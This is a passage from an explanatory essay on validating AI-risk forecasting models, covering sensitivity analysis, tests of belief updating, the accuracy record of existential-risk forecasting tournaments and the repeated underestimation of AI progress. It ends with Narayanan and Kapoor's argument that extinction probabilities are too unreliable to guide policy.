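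A further problem is that AI forecasters may have read about the events they are supposed to predict. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing one part of a model at a time with experiments. For example, researchers could run an uplift study with novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. If the modeller uses the result to set the estimate, the same result can't also test it. The laboratory trial with novices was a useful test because forecasters had committed to their predictions before the results came out.

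They also recommend keeping a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each assumption and the modeller's confidence in it. When a new AI system comes out or criminals try a new kind of attack, the list shows which numbers need checking. Most workshop participants preferred updates triggered by events like these to a fixed timetable.

### Finding the numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how much the output moves. It needs no outcomes. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each probability in the invented network while leaving the others alone. The original estimate for H is 3.17%.

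| Probability | Original | H if halved | H if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| H if S is true | 15% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| S if M is true | 40% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| M | 30% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| H if S is false | 1% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| S if M is false | 5% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

An expert's time is best spent on the rows near the top, whose probabilities could also change a decision. In the previous section, the regulator would not pass the $80 million reporting law at the original estimates. Doubling any one of the top three probabilities would make the law worth passing, but doubling either of the other two would not.

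Varying one number at a time understates the uncertainty. Halving all five numbers lowers H to 0.9%, and doubling them raises it to 16.6%. Experts in a field with so little data could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and their estimates may well all be too high or all be too low.

When several inputs change together, their effects depend on the order in which we count them. Suppose the probability of M and the probability of H given S both double, which raises the probability of H by 5.4 percentage points. The change in M accounts for 1.5 points if we count it first and 3.0 if we count it second. Its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, is the average over all possible orders, or 2.3 points. The other input accounts for the remaining 3.1 points.

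Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether such a ranking stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that the model's structure is at least coherent, but the model could still be inaccurate. SaferAI's models are well suited to this test because the human and AI panels gave very different estimates of the number of attackers. But if both panels have learned from the same incomplete reports, they could agree on the ranking and both be wrong.

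### When separate models agree

A similar doubt applies to agreement between whole models. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, models when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In 2026 it estimated this date in three ways: from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave one of its forecasters almost the same answer, which he took as some reason for more confidence.

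The agreement between the three methods is some reason for trust, but the same person chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same larger model. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although one of them had already seen the output of a simplified version. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three teams had each chosen their inputs without seeing the others' results.

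### Testing how estimates move

A forecaster's updates can be tested even when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest check applies the weighted-average rule over time. The probability a forecaster expects to hold, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the probability they hold before it, so a forecaster who expects to be more worried next month should be more worried now. If a project's estimates rise year after year, the earlier ones were probably too low.

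*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) adds a test of whether forecasters change their minds too much or too little. It measures the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. It measures the movement of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

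Q1 can again serve as the example. A yes moves M by 0.332 and a no moves it by 0.132, so the expected movement is:

0.285 × 0.332² + 0.715 × 0.132² = 0.0438.

The uncertainty of M starts at 0.21. It would rise to 0.233 after a yes and fall to 0.140 after a no, so its expected value after the answer is 0.166. The expected fall is therefore also 0.0438.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, then:

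movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q).

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The formula also shows that movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when forecasts tend to slide back towards 50%, as they do when people overreact to news and later correct themselves. Movement is smaller than the fall in uncertainty when forecasts tend to keep moving towards certainty, which is a sign of inertia.

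A single update shows little about whether the model deserves trust. The table compares three forecasters on Q1. The first uses the correct likelihood ratios, which make a yes 4 times as likely if M is true as if M is false. The second squares the ratios, which raises that figure to 16, and the third takes their square roots, which lowers it to 2.

| Forecaster | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
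|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts | 0.1260 | 0.1217 | 1.04 |
| Updates correctly | 0.0438 | 0.0438 | 1.00 |
| Underreacts | 0.0112 | 0.0136 | 0.82 |

The overreacting forecaster shifts their forecast almost three times as far as they should, but nearly passes the test because they also become much too certain. The errors are easier to see over many updates.

For a question that eventually resolves, the expected total movement from first forecast to resolution equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.204 for Q1. A single erratic forecast is weak evidence of incorrect updating. A forecast that starts at 50% would have to swing between 30% and 70% about 17 times before Augenblick and Rabin's test could reject correct updating with 95% confidence. Their rule of thumb is to use the average over many forecasts only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching 3 takes about 15 questions like Q1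 but almost a hundred outcomes as unlikely as H, so the test is much more practical for the proxies than for the catastrophe.

### What the movement test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, especially if they updated often, so excess movement seems to be a lasting habit. The forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, and people with more at stake may do better. Prices on a large sports betting market came within 5% of the correct ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction.

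The average can hide opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone monitoring AI risk might raise their estimate too much after each minor news story and too little after a serious incident. It makes sense to run the test separately on quiet weeks and on weeks when a question resolves.

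AI forecasters that answer every week could provide plenty of data, but random variation in their answers would look like overreaction. If each weekly forecast has an error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, unrelated to the previous week's, the errors add about 0.005 to the movement every week. Over six months they add 0.13, well over half of the total expected for Q1. Averaging several answers before each update would reduce this added movement.

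A network that follows Bayes' rule can also fail if its tables are wrong. Suppose questions like Q1 actually resolve yes half the time instead of 28.5% of the time. The probability of M would then average 40% after the answer is known, and the expected movement of 0.064 would be far above the expected fall in uncertainty of 0.024.

A forecaster can pass the movement test and still be inaccurate. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who updated correctly but started from 60% when they should have started from 50%. With 100 forecasts, the movement test detected the problem 6% of the time, about as often as it would by chance, while a simple test for drift detected it 52% of the time, so a project needs both tests.

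Expert panels have only begun to collect suitable data. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2026 its panel of AI experts, LEAP, repeated a question from an earlier wave for the first time. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Whether accuracy shows whom to believe

The hope behind much of this work is that short-term questions will reveal whose long-term judgement to trust. The best test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the four-month exercise in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

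The correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This is partly because accuracy varied little. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field scored almost the same, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so thoughtful forecasters had few chances to stand out. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but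 even the median didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

Many of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI. Some were about green technology, where participants were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. There's no strong reason to think someone who got this right knows more about controlling AI.

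Nobody can yet use these scores to give the worried or the sceptical more weight, although the null result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judgements about catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds a smaller piece of evidence, with a similar result, from a survey of forecasts for 2025. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected this later.

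Proxies can still inform a model even if they don't settle who is the better forecaster. A yes on Q1 raises the probability of M for everyone who accepts the tables. But this works only to the extent that people agree on the tables, and the two camps in the earlier adversarial collaboration disagreed a lot about what the evidence would mean. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine.

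### The record on AI progress

As a group, the tournament's participants did greatly underestimate AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
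| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI resolved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and several proof-checking programs confirmed the proof (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that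 a week earlier forecasters had still expected this in 2035 (quoted in Zvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

How wrong such forecasts were depends on how the question was worded. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. But that question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude and released the proof as computer code, so the proof might not count. The LEAP panel's version also accepts AI that "substantially" assists in a solution.

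*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Among the main groups, only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. He also found that he had predicted slower progress than occurred.

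Other forecasters have done better. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 participants, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research and a test of advanced mathematics, and slightly too high on a test of programming. Their median forecast for the top score on Cybench, one of SaferAI's two hacking benchmarks, was much too low, at 62% compared with an actual 82%. In an older survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

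The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes in detail how rapid AI progress might unfold. In 2026 the group compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, something the scenario expected after 12 months would take 16. The group graded its own work and dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and the result depends on which measures it includes. Still, a detailed scenario with dates is much easier to check than a general warning. The group considers its prediction of public attention to AI its biggest error. It was also wrong about China, which has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

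### One error or a bad method

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for the repeated underestimates. Some experts think they may just be bad luck. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and because AI's abilities tend to improve together, all the misses since 2022 may amount to one unlucky event. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the "scaling laws" that relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual method starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly for the present case.

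How much we should learn from the four results in the table depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they all had the same cause, that ratio would be closer to 2.5, which is the experts' average probability divided by the superforecasters'.

One correlated error is a good explanation for the misses in four forecasts made in the same year. It's less convincing for the 5% forecast in 2026, because the earlier misses were public by then, and forecasters who had fully learned from them should no longer have been wrong in a predictable direction. By the drift test above, repeated surprises in the same direction count against the method. The evidence isn't conclusive, since there have been only a few years of surprises and people are more likely to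 write about dramatic misses than about forecasts that came true.

Extending the trend did at least as well as the tournament's participants. The Cybench forecasts were low partly because some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. A modeller can therefore reasonably start from the trend when forecasting capability nodes, and ask for specific reasons before going below it.

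Raising every number in the model by the same amount would be a mistake, because forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's participants expected annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they also expected public concern about AI to rise about three times as much as it did, and forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A model could therefore underestimate how quickly AI capabilities will advance and still overestimate the harm that follows.

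### "Too unreliable to inform policy"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely at all on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They made the argument in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They support quantitative forecasting in general, however, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

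Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases, as physics does for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves judgement, and they worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look like the result of a tested method.

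They also have a political objection. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially if the policy is burdensome and falls more heavily on some people than others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models. They think a state shouldn't impose such burdens on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

A causal model solves only part of this problem. Some nodes have past cases, such as ransomware attacks or incidents reported by developers, but the probabilities that connect them to an unprecedented catastrophe are still judgements. Linking those judgements in a diagram doesn't make them a theory. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model can't be shown to be valid if nobody has checked it against outcomes.

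Their defence is that a model can be useful without predicting accurately. Building one forces people to state their assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence, even before anyone adds numbers. Adding numbers then shows which assumptions cause a disagreement, such as assumptions about how often a serious incident becomes a disaster. Harford is less sure that numbers help in practice, and wonders whether exchanging probabilities of doom is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

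A model can also rank protective measures even when people disagree about the size of the risk. In the invented network, suppose the reporting law cuts the chance of a serious incident by a quarter, while an emergency response team would cut by a third the chance that such an incident leads to a $10 billion one. The table shows the probability of H with the original five probabilities, with all five halved, and with all five doubled.

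| Version of the network | No action | Reporting law | Response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All halved | 0.86% | 0.77% | 0.73% |
| Original | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| All doubled | 16.6% | 12.9% | 11.4% |

The response team comes out ahead in every row, although the estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 19. It would do so whatever the five probabilities were. But the ranking depends on the assumed effects of the two measures. If the law prevented 40% of serious incidents, it would do better than the team at the original numbers.

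A regulator also can't tell from the ranking whether either measure is worth its cost. That depends on the size of the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of it. Their objection is strongest against expensive policies that only a high estimate would justify, such as a long pause in AI development. It is much weaker against inexpensive measures that would be worth taking even at the lowest estimate in the range, or against using a model to decide what to measure next.
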